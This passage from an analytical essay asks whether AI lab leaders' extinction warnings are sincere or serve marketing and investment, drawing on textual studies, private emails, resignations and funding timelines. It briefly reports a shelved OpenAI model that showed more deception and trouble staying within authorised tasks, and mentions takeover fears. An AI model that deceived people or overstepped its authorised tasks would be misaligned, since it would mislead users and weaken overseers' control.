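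### Indispensable without saying so

The fourth operation, implicit indispensability, matters most for the marketing charge. A writer makes the company seem necessary to the future without presenting it as a business that has something to sell. Barkett lists five ways of doing this:

- "We" slides between humanity and the company without any signal that the meaning has changed.
- The essay describes enormous problems to which the company's technical programme is the answer.
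- No other builder or route comes up, so the company's role looks like a fact of life.
- Readers trust the executive about the future because his company is building it, and the future he describes makes the company more important still.
- The cost of not going ahead is the continued suffering of the world's poorest people, so critics have to justify delay.

The companies don't have to call themselves indispensable, Barkett writes, because "they need only describe a future that cannot be reached without them".

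Much of the evidence for this comes from what the executives left out. Barkett reports that neither essay mentions competitors, revenue or the commercial side of AI development, and that Anthropic's name appears only twice in Amodei's. This is slightly inaccurate, since Amodei names Anthropic at least three times and says that "powerful market forces" drive the development of AI, though that remark is about the industry, not his own company's interests.

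A passage on foreign policy supports the idea more directly. Amodei proposes that a coalition of democracies secure the supply of AI chips, keep them from adversaries, and share AI's benefits with countries that join. He compares the offer to Atoms for Peace and gives companies an explicit role, writing that the plan would need "close cooperation between private AI companies and democratic governments". This is the closest the essay comes to comparing AI to the bomb, but the comparison is to nuclear diplomacy rather than to the scale of the bomb's danger. Elsewhere he mentions nuclear power as a technology held back by regulation or misplaced fears.

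Barkett credits Altman with a single concession to risk but doesn't mention another warning in his essay. Altman wrote, in a line quoted by Fast Company Middle East, that without enough infrastructure AI will be a scarce resource "that wars get fought over" and mostly a tool for the rich. His remedy is more chips, energy and computing power, which OpenAI needed anyway. This warning is the closest either essay comes to what critics describe, because a frightening prospect supports the company's own plans, although the danger here is too little AI.

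### Position or strategy

Altman writes like a prophet and Amodei like a scientist, but they construct the argument in the same way. The simplest explanation is that both executives wrote what suited their businesses. Barkett accepts this as a partial explanation, since talk of inevitability supports a company's valuation and humanitarian language helps with regulators. But OpenAI and Anthropic are competitors with different attitudes to risk, and they stand to gain by sounding different.

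Barkett concludes that the pattern is "not only a choice but also a compulsion", produced by both companies' position. They work at the technical frontier under few settled rules, with enormous sums at stake and a public that doubts their motives. Anyone running such a company needs to explain why a private business should make decisions for humanity, and this kind of essay offers an explanation. It also helps create the role of steward that the executive then appears to fill.

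Disclosure rules or different advisers might change the pattern if it were only a communications strategy, but if it comes from the companies' position, a new chief executive would probably write much the same essay. Barkett therefore wants forums where the companies have to present their interests as interests, on equal terms with everyone else's.

Two examples that fit the pattern can't establish its cause, however. Barkett concedes that companies in a new and uncertain field may imitate each other, or may all benefit from promoting the same vision. Amodei also worked at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, so a shared background could explain some of the resemblance. There is no comparable company without the pattern. Barkett calls this informative because no other firm is in quite the same position, but it seems more accurate to call the argument untested. Barkett suggests looking next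 at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Essays by enthusiasts who don't run a company would also be useful, because if they argue the same way, the companies' position can't be the whole explanation.

Barkett's argument, even if only partly correct, weakens the common inference that when an executive's prose serves the company's interests, someone planned it that way. As Serazio said of the warnings, it can serve those interests without such planning.

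### Fourteen texts and two scores

Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, examined a larger set of texts. Pérez-Urbina started with a list of 19 people who direct or finance AI development and, from 32 eligible texts, kept two by each of the seven who had written most substantially on the subject: Altman, Amodei, Sundar Pichai, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI, and the investors Marc Andreessen, Vinod Khosla and Hemant Taneja. The texts are blog posts, opinion articles and book chapters of at least 750 words, dating from 2017 to 2025.

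These rules exclude most of the famous bomb comparisons. Altman made his to a reporter and on a podcast, and the extinction statement is only one sentence long. The rules also exclude Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, because neither had published an eligible text.

The "doctrine" of the title is an excessive trust in technology as the best answer to social problems. Pérez-Urbina tagged sentences that express or contradict this trust, and those that show how the writer deals with concerns about AI, for instance by admitting them, dismissing them or proposing a solution. Pérez-Urbina then counted the tags per thousand words, giving the weightier ones double value. The adherence score is the total in favour of the doctrine minus the total against it, so a text with 10 points in favour and 5 against scores 5. The balance score is the smaller total divided by the sum of both, here 5 divided by 15,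 or about 0.33. A balance score of 0 is completely one-sided and 0.5 is evenly balanced.

The executives differed widely. Andreessen's two texts were extremely one-sided in their enthusiasm, while Amodei's 2023 remarks on Anthropic's safety policy were strongly critical of the doctrine. Ten of the 14 texts combined a near-utopian future with the idea that technology is the main or inevitable engine of progress. Five of the seven authors became more favourable to technology over time, and Pichai went from slightly critical in 2020 to strongly favourable in 2025. This is weak evidence against the theory that fear is the better pitch, since these authors mostly wrote more about promise as investment grew. There are only two texts per author, and Pérez-Urbina warns that a change of audience can produce the same shift.

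In 13 of the 14 texts, the writer admitted a risk and then responded in a way that favoured technology, such as by proposing a technical fix or playing the concern down. Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the exception, admits no risks. Pérez-Urbina considers it particularly insidious to pair an admitted risk with a technical fix, because repetition makes more technology look like the natural answer to harm from technology.

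The scoring builds in some of that suspicion. Admitting a risk counts as one point against the doctrine, while proposing a technical solution counts as two points in favour. If someone writes one sentence saying that AI could escape human control and another calling for research on how to control it, they would therefore be scored as an enthusiast. Many safety researchers with nothing to sell would score the same way. Engineers who find a fault usually propose an engineering solution, and the codes can't distinguish that habit from empty reassurance.

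The two studies also disagree about *Machines of Loving Grace*. Barkett finds the same structure in it as in Altman's essay. Pérez-Urbina places the two far apart, reading Altman's as strongly in favour of the doctrine and Amodei's as "benign techno-optimism", in which the writer doubts that technology brings progress automatically and proposes remedies that aren't technical. Amodei's doubts about democracy make this the more convincing reading. But Pérez-Urbina also suggests that the benign version could be a more sophisticated way of keeping the industry in charge. By that reasoning, an executive who leaves out caveats is guilty of hype, and including them only raises a different suspicion. Barkett's self-exemption move raises a similar difficulty, because a writer's denial of grandiosity counts as further evidence of it.

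### Words, motives and readers

Counting words requires less judgement than close reading. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) covers 454 documents that OpenAI published between December 2015 and July 2025. In the company's web articles, uses of "safe" and related words rose from 64 in 2022 to 687 in 2024, and uses of "risk" rose from 45 to 386. "Ethics" and its variants never appeared more than seven times a year, and some of those uses described a new compliance chief's previous job at Uber. The yearly totals depend partly on how much OpenAI published, but that doesn't explain why "safe" and "risk" appeared so much more often than "ethics".

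This gives the distraction claim only a little support, because "safety" can refer to protecting children as well as preventing extinction, and someone can write about biased software without using the word "ethics".

Studies of this kind can show how a writer assigns authority, including who gets to act, whose decisions are obscured, and which remedies seem natural. They can't show motive, because a sincere executive and a cynical one could write the same sentence. Establishing motive takes other evidence, such as private statements or actions executives took against their own interests. Pérez-Urbina says the scores don't measure anyone's beliefs. Close reading also can't show how a text affects readers. Experiments can measure that effect, which Barkett and Pérez-Urbina both leave to future research.

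The executives' darker writing has also had less scrutiny than their optimism. Neither study covers the 38-page sequel about the dangers that Amodei published in January 2026. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted the essay's claim that "Humanity is about to be handed almost unimaginable power". A reader using Barkett's method would notice that the sentence doesn't say who is handing over the power. One line isn't enough to judge the essay, but texts like this are suited to testing whether warnings of danger also make the companies look indispensable.

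### Scholars who use the same history

People with nothing to market also use the nuclear comparison, which counts against the charge that it is a marketing device. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly and policy works that draw lessons for governing AI from nuclear history. Most of the people who wrote those works have no AI product to sell. The exceptions include a strategy paper that Dan Hendrycks wrote with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the AI data company Scale AI.

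Hatz sorts the works into four problem areas. Some of the works deal with the early years of a transformative technology, especially the period between the discovery of fission in 1938 and the first atomic test in 1945. Toby Ord, for example, found that Soviet spies had defeated the Manhattan Project's security. He concluded that AI developers shouldn't postpone safety work until just before they build a powerful system, because rivals would be too close behind to leave time for it.

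Works on international security borrow from deterrence theory. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang adapted mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which the threat of attacks on critical AI infrastructure deters any country from seeking dominance through superintelligence. Hatz also reports that scholars tend to reject "arms race" as a description of AI competition as a whole, because AI has many uses and isn't a specific weapon.

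Writers on international institutions consider treaties and inspectorates, often with the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model. Because software is hard to inspect, several propose controlling advanced chips instead, much as governments control uranium and plutonium. But chips are harder to detect because they aren't radioactive, and controls on hardware may no longer help once someone releases a trained model.

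Work on domestic safety regulation draws more on the example of nuclear power stations than on that of bombs. One proposal would require developers to show in advance that certain risks stay below a set threshold. Others cover insurance, legal liability and the reporting of accidents and near misses.

Critics object that AI and the atomic bomb are too different, but Hatz replies that the analogy can still be useful. It provides concepts for describing how rivals behave, and it makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, because governments once seriously considered putting atomic energy under international control. It also provides a warning that doesn't depend on AI physically resembling a bomb. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the American proposal for such control, which it saw as an attempt to secure American dominance. A scheme that locks in one country's lead in AI is likewise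 unlikely to look fair to the others.

Hatz's review is also biased, because it left out works that didn't engage closely with a nuclear case or didn't make recommendations for AI. Most of the authors it included had therefore decided that the history was worth using. Scholars can also benefit from a frightening subject, as Vinsel pointed out about research grants. And they aren't isolated from the companies. Allan Dafoe, who co-wrote a study of the Baruch Plan, is among the people Amodei thanks for reviewing drafts of *Machines of Loving Grace*.

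Still, using the comparison isn't by itself a sign of marketing, because many people without a product to sell have found it useful too. Some of them have used it to argue against the industry's own ideas. In 2023, OpenAI proposed the kind of inspectorate known as an "IAEA for AI". Hatz reviews analyses of this idea, and most of them stress how poorly the model fits. They cite the agency's past trouble with enforcement, the speed of AI development and the lack of any agreement about AI's risks like the one that followed Hiroshima.

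## Whether the warnings are sincere

What executives have said to other audiences, at other times and in private, helps show what they believe, as does what they have given up. Someone who warned of extinction purely for commercial reasons would do so only when it helped their business, and would sound calmer in private.

### Who warns and who doesn't

If frightening people helped the AI business in general, the executives who have earned the most from AI should do it the most. In late 2024, two years after ChatGPT appeared, nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms, but Elon Musk was the only head of a Big Tech company who had said outright that AI might end humanity.

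Most of the others dismissed the idea. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told *Wired* in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of artificial general intelligence. Asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, Mark Zuckerberg chose "more hysterical". He later said, more carefully, that nothing the field would work on in the next year was close to posing such a risk. Jeff Bezos called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018, and his successor at Amazon, Andy Jassy, told shareholders in 2024 about a "GenAI revolution" without mentioning extinction. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, and Sundar Pichai of Google were partial exceptions. Scott signed the 2023 extinction statement, and Pichai told CBS that humanity might at some point lose control of the technology.

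Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, has perhaps gained more from the AI boom than anyone, because his company makes most of the chips that train large models. In 2023 he told the *New Yorker* that AI was no different from a microwave oven. *AI leaders clash over safety fears* (Martindale, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI called for outside governance, while Huang called the worries "made up". Days later he told CBS there was a "0% chance" that 2030 would be the end of the world. He said it made no sense for the people building AI to stir up fear of it, so they had to be doing it for "ulterior reasons", though he admitted he didn't know what these were. Hong (2026) reports both remarks in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*.

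Huang also told the journalist Ezra Klein that Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance of catastrophe was "not grounded on science". Scribner (2026) points out in *Enough predictions* that Hinton himself had told CNN in August that such figures amounted to a "wild guess". Huang's own figure of zero has no better foundation, even if it covered only the years to 2030.

Huang's account of the motives has also changed. In May 2026 he said that people who become chief executives adopt a "God complex" and soon think they know everything, according to Fortune (2026). That would make them sincere but deluded. By July he was suggesting to Axios that some companies hoped for "regulations to their advantage" (*Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist*, 2026). In September he said that the labs really wanted relief from existing laws. Huang has his own interest in the matter, because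 Nvidia supplies both OpenAI and Anthropic and would probably sell fewer chips if they slowed down.

Huang's position counts against the view that fear makes money for the whole industry, because Nvidia should then be warning the loudest. It counts less against the state claim, since a lab that sells access to a few very powerful models might do well under strict licensing, while a chip supplier would not. Martindale also found that supporters of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were far less keen on a slowdown than the leading Western labs. The companies' positions therefore roughly match their interests in regulation, although people who fear AI are also more likely to found a lab devoted to making it safe.

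Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, studied a much larger group, the world's 100 largest companies by market value and 100 picked at random from the next 900. They searched 539 public documents from these 200 companies for any acknowledgement of 24 kinds of AI risk. They estimated that 62 percent of the 1,000 largest companies acknowledged no AI risk, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 54 to 70 percent.

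Most of these companies don't develop AI, and the silence of an oil company or a food manufacturer is weak evidence of what its leaders believe. The 13 developers of general-purpose AI among the largest 100, such as Google's parent company and Meta, are a better comparison. Eleven of them acknowledged that AI can discriminate, a harm it already does, but only two acknowledged misalignment, meaning AI that acts against the goals of its designers or users. Large listed developers evidently don't use their official documents to spread fear of misaligned AI. But OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies at the centre of the dispute, are missing from the sample because their shares weren't publicly traded.

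Critics can reply that start-ups, unlike incumbents, need attention. Microsoft and Amazon already have customers, and a frightened public could only cause them trouble. A new lab has to persuade researchers and investors that a small company could matter to the whole world. This explains the early years of DeepMind and OpenAI fairly well, but the autumn of 2026 less well. By then Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A company with that much money doesn't need to frighten anyone to get noticed, though it may still want something from governments.

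People outside AI companies share the worry too. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, who had presented papers at large AI conferences. More than half gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Alexander, a blogger who has long written about AI risk, concludes that people inside the companies are no more alarmed than people outside. He offers no matching survey of lab employees, so that comparison rests on examples. Still, if a belief is common among researchers with nothing to sell, it is less surprising that an executive would hold it too.

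### Warnings before there was a product

Alexander's best evidence is a 62-page transcript of a discussion from October 2013, when OpenAI and Anthropic didn't exist yet and Dario Amodei didn't work in the technology industry. Amodei took part in the discussion, which was about how to prevent superintelligence from destroying humanity. Another participant was Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer who did most to popularise the idea that superintelligence could do this.

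The other founders also began warning about AI early. Shane Legg called it his "number 1 risk for this century" in 2011, a year after he co-founded DeepMind and long before the company had anything to sell the public. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Later that year he said AI would "most likely sort of lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* collects these statements, along with Musk's opinion that AI is "far more dangerous than nukes".

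Alexander overstates the case when he says the leaders were giving "the exact same warnings" before they had companies. In a 2017 interview for the podcast *80,000 Hours*, when Amodei worked on safety at OpenAI, he said he could see no reason in principle why an AI couldn't destroy humanity, but he called this a "tail risk", an unlikely outcome that people should take seriously. His September 2026 warning about AI taking over the internet is far more urgent, perhaps only because AI had improved so much. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026) reports that even then he said it might happen unless companies spent more time on safeguards. Amodei's worry about competition has changed less. In the 2017 interview he said he feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety, and hoped they could learn to cooperate.

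Even founders with no product could have an incentive to warn about AI, because taking the danger seriously could appeal to investors who shared their concern. The philosopher Émile Torres, who wrote the 2024 Salon article, shows that some of the industry's first investors moved in the same circles as the people who feared AI. Legg and Demis Hassabis both spoke in 2010 at the Singularity Summit, an annual conference that Yudkowsky had co-founded. Afterwards Hassabis went to see another of the conference's founders, the investor Peter Thiel, who put $1.85 million into DeepMind. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who considers AI the biggest risk of the century, invested in DeepMind the following year and later led a $124 million funding round for Anthropic.

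This weakens the argument from timing but doesn't overturn it. Amodei was not raising money in 2013, and a 62-page strategy discussion among enthusiasts would be a strange way to advertise. Torres doesn't accuse the founders of pretending either, and says many of them thought that someone would build AI eventually and that it might as well be them. Torres compares this to drilling a hole in a boat and then demanding to be captain.

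The founders may also have persuaded themselves that their warnings are true. Someone who formed the belief honestly in 2013 could have kept it because it makes his work seem the most important in the world. Early statements can't rule this out, and Huang's remark about a God complex suggests something similar. But anyone who argues this accepts that the founders are sincere and is questioning whether they are right.

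Altman's record is harder to interpret than Amodei's, because his tone changed as OpenAI grew. In May 2023 he signed the statement on extinction. By November, shortly before OpenAI's board briefly removed him, he was saying that he didn't think we would all go extinct and that we were heading for "the best world ever". His 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* doesn't mention extinction. When a Fox News interviewer later asked what would happen if an AI tool decided to take over, he said that the internet was already smarter than any individual, and added, "I think we know how to deal with that".

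Sam Altman later began to sound worried again. In April 2026, after a firebombing and shortly before a shooting near his property, he wrote that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified", as Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* reports. In September he agreed with Amodei on the "need to pace the frontier", according to Hindustan Times' *AI ‘doomsday’ debate* (2026).

An opportunist could have followed this course, warning while a start-up needed recruits, reassuring people when it wanted to avoid regulation, and warning again once the public was alarmed. A sincere person could have too, relaxing when ChatGPT turned out to be manageable and growing worried when more powerful systems began acting on their own. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in July 2026 that their models had acted this way. But the simplest version of the claim that the warnings are meant to attract investment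 fits Altman's record poorly, because he played down extinction in years when OpenAI needed more and more capital. Amodei likewise published the optimistic *Machines of Loving Grace* while Anthropic was trying to raise money.

### What they wrote in private

Musk co-founded OpenAI with Altman, then sued him and the company in 2024, and the lawsuit made some of their early correspondence public. On 25 May 2015, Altman emailed Musk that he had been wondering whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI. He thought it almost certainly couldn't, so it would be good if "someone other than Google" did it first.

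While running Y Combinator (YC), a firm that invests in and advises start-ups, Altman asked Musk "whether it would be good for YC to start a Manhattan Project for AI". He thought he could recruit many of the fifty or so best people. Under his proposal, a nonprofit would hold the technology on behalf of the world, the staff would get "startup-like compensation if it works", and the project would "aggressively support all regulation". Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation". Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the full exchange.

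Altman made this bomb comparison in private, four years before his dinner with the reporter Cade Metz. Like the remark at that dinner, it is about effort. He doesn't mention extinction, but he asks whether humanity can be stopped from developing AI, which suggests that he didn't consider it harmless. The email also contains the argument that the labs still give for carrying on, that someone will build AI anyway, so Altman was using that argument before he had a company to defend.

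Altman's private email to Musk could still have been a pitch. Musk was very rich and known for fearing AI, so telling him that you shared his fear would have been good salesmanship. Nine months after the email, Altman asked him for $20 million a year for three years, according to The Tech Emails Files, an archive of documents from the case. In Altman's favour, he had said much the same thing on his blog three months before he wrote to Musk.

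A longer email from September 2017 gives more detail about the founders' motives. Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two of the other founders, sent it to Musk and Altman during negotiations over who would control a planned company. They wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Hassabis might create such a dictatorship at DeepMind, but told Musk that the structure he wanted would let him become a dictator himself.

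This was also a convenient thing to say, since they were bargaining with Musk over control. It is more revealing that they admitted letting the prospect of "financial return 2-3 years down the line" drive their decisions. They called this attitude wrong and compared it to that of experts who dismiss AI safety because they don't really believe they will ever build AGI. In private, then, the two treated the danger as real and admitted that they had been thinking about the money.

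They also asked Altman, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" and how it connected to his political goals. They said they hadn't been able to fully trust his judgement because his reasons for wanting to be chief executive kept changing. If colleagues who had worked with him for almost two years couldn't tell what drove him, outsiders should be cautious about inferring it from interviews.

Metz's book *Genius Makers* describes a 2014 meeting at which Zuckerberg tried to persuade Musk to tone down his warnings. Metz writes that Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think companies like Facebook would harm the world by moving into AI. At least one executive of an incumbent company, then, privately thought that talk of extinction was bad for business, which fits the theory that start-ups and incumbents have different interests.

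Nobody in these messages treats the danger as a story for outsiders. But a lawsuit over whether OpenAI abandoned its mission is more likely to bring out emails about the mission than marketing plans from the same years, if there were any.

### What a costly act can show

People can issue warnings they don't believe, so safety advocates often point to sacrifices as evidence of sincerity. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more likely a believer is to make the sacrifice than a cynic.

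Suppose an observer initially thinks an insider is as likely to believe the warnings as not. The figures below are invented to illustrate the reasoning.

| What the insider does | Chance of this if they believe | Chance of this if they don't | Observer's new estimate that they believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives an alarming interview | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Announces a short delay that also wins praise | 60% | 30% | 67% |
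| Resigns and gives up a fortune | 20% | 2% | 91% |
| Stays and keeps the shares | 80% | 98% | 45% |

In the third row, a believer is ten times as likely as a cynic to resign, so a resignation raises the odds that someone is a believer from even to ten to one, or about 91 percent. The last row shows why critics can't infer much from the fact that most people stay. If only a fifth of believers would ever give up a fortune, most believers stay too, so staying lowers the estimate by only five points.

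The resignations are the best real examples. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although Alexander reports that refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. OpenAI later said that it had never cancelled anyone's vested shares and would not do so, but Kokotajlo had to decide without that assurance, so his refusal is still evidence of what he believed. He puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80 percent. Alexander adds that Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in shares when he left Anthropic.

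Leaving can also bring rewards, such as attention, a nonprofit to run or the respect of friends who share the worry. Few people would give up millions of dollars for these. It is harder to know how typical those who leave are, because the most frightened employees are the most likely to resign and explain why in public. Their resignations show that they meant their warnings, but are only indirect evidence about the colleagues who stayed.

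Some departures were much less costly. Amodei and six colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. They took a risk, but they became owners of a competitor. Paul Christiano, who had worked with Amodei on safety at OpenAI, left the same year and started a nonprofit for research on aligning AI. He has said there is a fifty-fifty chance of doom soon after AI reaches human level. Christiano's choice is better evidence of fear than Amodei's because there was less money in it.

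Musk's conduct is a reason to doubt that his warnings are sincere. In early 2023 he signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause, and four months later he announced his own AI company, xAI. He gave up very little by signing. He may have thought the world needed a lab run by someone who understood the danger, but someone who only wanted his competitors to stop for half a year would also have signed.

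Companies can also signal sincerity at their own expense by holding back products. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, then shelved it. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. In September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the model had shown more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks.

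A company that gives up a planned release in a competitive market loses money and prestige. But even a company with no fear of extinction might well hold back a model that deceives people and oversteps its instructions, to avoid lawsuits and angry customers. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Its decision to give up the earlier release shows that its safety tests can stop a launch. That is important, but it is weaker evidence of whether the company's leaders fear human extinction.

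Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model is easier to connect to the warnings. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had put off the training by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

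The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, modelled Anthropic's six-week training delay and found that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. An effect much shorter than six weeks is to be expected, since Anthropic is only one of several labs and its smaller-scale research continues. Critics can fairly cite this figure as evidence that the delay does little for the world's safety. But the delay's value as a sign of sincerity depends on what Anthropic gave up, and six weeks could hurt a company whose competitors keep training. How much it gave up is hard to estimate from outside. Its existing models kept earning money during the delay, and the announcement was good publicity among people who worry about AI.

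The delay is also more than Anthropic had led investors to expect. Mowshowitz, a commentator who follows the labs closely, concluded from the prospectus it filed in October that the company would let outside evaluators work inside it but would slow down only as part of an industry-wide arrangement. A month later it slowed down slightly on its own. A company interested only in appearances could have kept to its original position and blamed its competitors.

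All the labs keep building AI despite their warnings, and many critics consider this the most revealing thing they do. But anyone who believes, as Altman did in 2015, that AI is coming regardless would nearly always keep building, and so would a cynic, so the founders' sincerity is very hard to test.

A better test of sincerity would be whether a lab slowed down when its rivals were willing to do the same. In 2017 Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley proposed a coalition of labs that would eventually work with an international body modelled on NATO. Amodei has wanted something like this for about nine years, which would be an unusually long time to keep up a pretence, and he now asks for legislation as well. But an offer to slow down if everybody else does requires almost nothing of the person making it until everybody else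 agrees.

### Employees, founders and companies

The case for sincerity is much stronger for some people at the labs than for others, and the labs themselves don't have beliefs in the way that people do. The case is strongest for employees who gave up money. Coxon says senior colleagues share the fear and are franker about it in private. That is useful testimony, but it is one person's account of what others think.

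The founders of a single company can also differ. In a *New Yorker* investigation that Alexander quotes, Hedley recalled that Brockman couldn't see how a coalition would help OpenAI beat its competitors and kept asking, "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?" This was in 2017, the year Brockman and Sutskever confessed to Musk and Altman that they had paid too much attention to financial return. Brockman may have feared an AI dictatorship and also been preoccupied with winning, since he could have seen an OpenAI victory as the way to prevent one.

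Altman's word carries less weight than Amodei's, partly because his tone has changed and partly because colleagues have accused him of dishonesty. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) reports that the same investigation described memos by OpenAI staff, including Sutskever and Amodei, about "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations" by Altman. These are accusations, and Sutskever and Amodei both went on to found rival companies. The memos concern Altman's honesty in general and don't show that he invented his fear of AI, but they are a reason to rely more on his conduct and earliest statements than on his recent interviews.

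What a company says depends on its lawyers, investors and competitors as well as its founders. For example, Anthropic's prospectus, the document American companies file before selling shares to the public, told investors that the company's own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Its list of risks is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) calls these warnings the wildest in the history of such filings.

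The length of the list is weak evidence of belief, because companies write these sections partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and adding a warning takes little effort. Mowshowitz found that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most failures of alignment as ordinary business problems. In his view, Anthropic wants to claim a great mission while sounding as normal as possible, so it plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. It also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. His reading is hard to reconcile with the theory that Anthropic uses fear to attract investors. It also shows that a company can soften a warning for an audience even when its founders believe it.

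Whether a company acts on its founders' fears depends on who can overrule them. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's founders will largely control it for the foreseeable future through a special class of shares. Together with the employees, they can override the trust meant to protect the company's public purpose. Amodei and his co-founders can therefore choose to act on their fears, and have less excuse than most executives if they don't.

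The strongest recent evidence against OpenAI concerns its treatment of its own safety staff. In October 2026 it announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

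The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and replied that talking to METR was the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety. The Associated Press reported both accounts.

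Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what information the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. If OpenAI is right, the episode is weak evidence about its attitude to risk, because a company that feared its models would also want to keep their details secure. If the researchers are right, OpenAI punished people for helping an independent evaluator look for the dangers its leaders warn about. That would mean the leaders' fear had too little influence on how the company treated the people it employed to act on it, but it would not prove that Altman or anyone else was lying about the dangers.

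## Whether the warnings attract investment

A warning can be sincere and still bring in money, so the claim that warnings attract investment needs its own evidence. Serazio and other critics suggest that when investors hear that AI could end civilization, they infer that it must be able to do almost any paid work, which would make almost any valuation look reasonable.

A warning can attract investment only if investors believe it or expect other investors to. They must also think that the company giving the warning will collect the profits, and that these will outweigh the lawsuits, regulation and delays that a dangerous product tends to bring.

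The risk of extinction may deter investors less than one would expect. If AI kills everyone, government bonds and supermarket shares become worthless along with AI shares, so an investor choosing between them can ignore that outcome. The State of AI, a news site, wrote that in Evan Hubinger's scenario "the portfolio is not the thing at risk".

A share that pays $100 if a lab comes to dominate the economy, and nothing otherwise, is worth about $10 to an investor who gives that outcome a 10 percent chance. Suppose a warning then persuades the investor that the lab has a 15 percent chance of dominating the economy, but also that there is a 10 percent chance everyone dies. The payout is only useful in the 90 percent of futures where people survive, and the lab dominates in one in six of those, so the share is now worth almost $17. A smaller disaster, such as a cyberattack that led to lawsuits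 against one lab, would lower the value of that lab's shares but not of bonds, just as burning trucks would hurt Ford's shares.

### Warnings beside valuations

Warnings and money have often arrived close together.

| Date | What executives or employees said | What happened to the money |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2019 | Altman compares OpenAI's scale to that of the Manhattan Project | Microsoft had agreed days earlier to invest $1 billion in OpenAI |
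| May 2023 | Altman and Amodei sign the statement on extinction risk | Funding for generative AI grows almost eightfold after 2022 |
| October 2024 | Amodei publishes the optimistic *Machines of Loving Grace* | Anthropic is trying to raise money |
| January 2026 | Amodei publishes a long essay on AI's dangers | In May, a private funding round values Anthropic at $965 billion |
| June 2026 | Anthropic suggests that the world might benefit from a slowdown | Anthropic has just filed a draft prospectus, and OpenAI, valued at $852 billion, files one too |
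| September 2026 | Coxon and Hubinger warn of extinction, and Amodei calls for a slower pace | Altman rules out a flotation of OpenAI in 2026 |
| October 2026 | Anthropic's public prospectus mentions existential risk | In November, the flotation values Anthropic at $1.5 trillion |
| 30 November 2026 | Amodei delays training and again calls for a slower pace | Anthropic's shares rise almost 16 percent in a day |

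A funding round that falls close to a warning proves little about whether the warning attracted the money, partly because executives warn about AI so often. If they did it once a month, no funding round could fall more than about two weeks from the nearest warning. The investment can also come first. Microsoft had already committed its money when Altman mentioned the Manhattan Project in 2019.

A bigger problem is that AI improved throughout this period. Better models bring in more revenue and also give people more reason to be afraid, so warnings and valuations would rise together even if investors ignored every warning. Swoboda and colleagues made a similar argument about ChatGPT.

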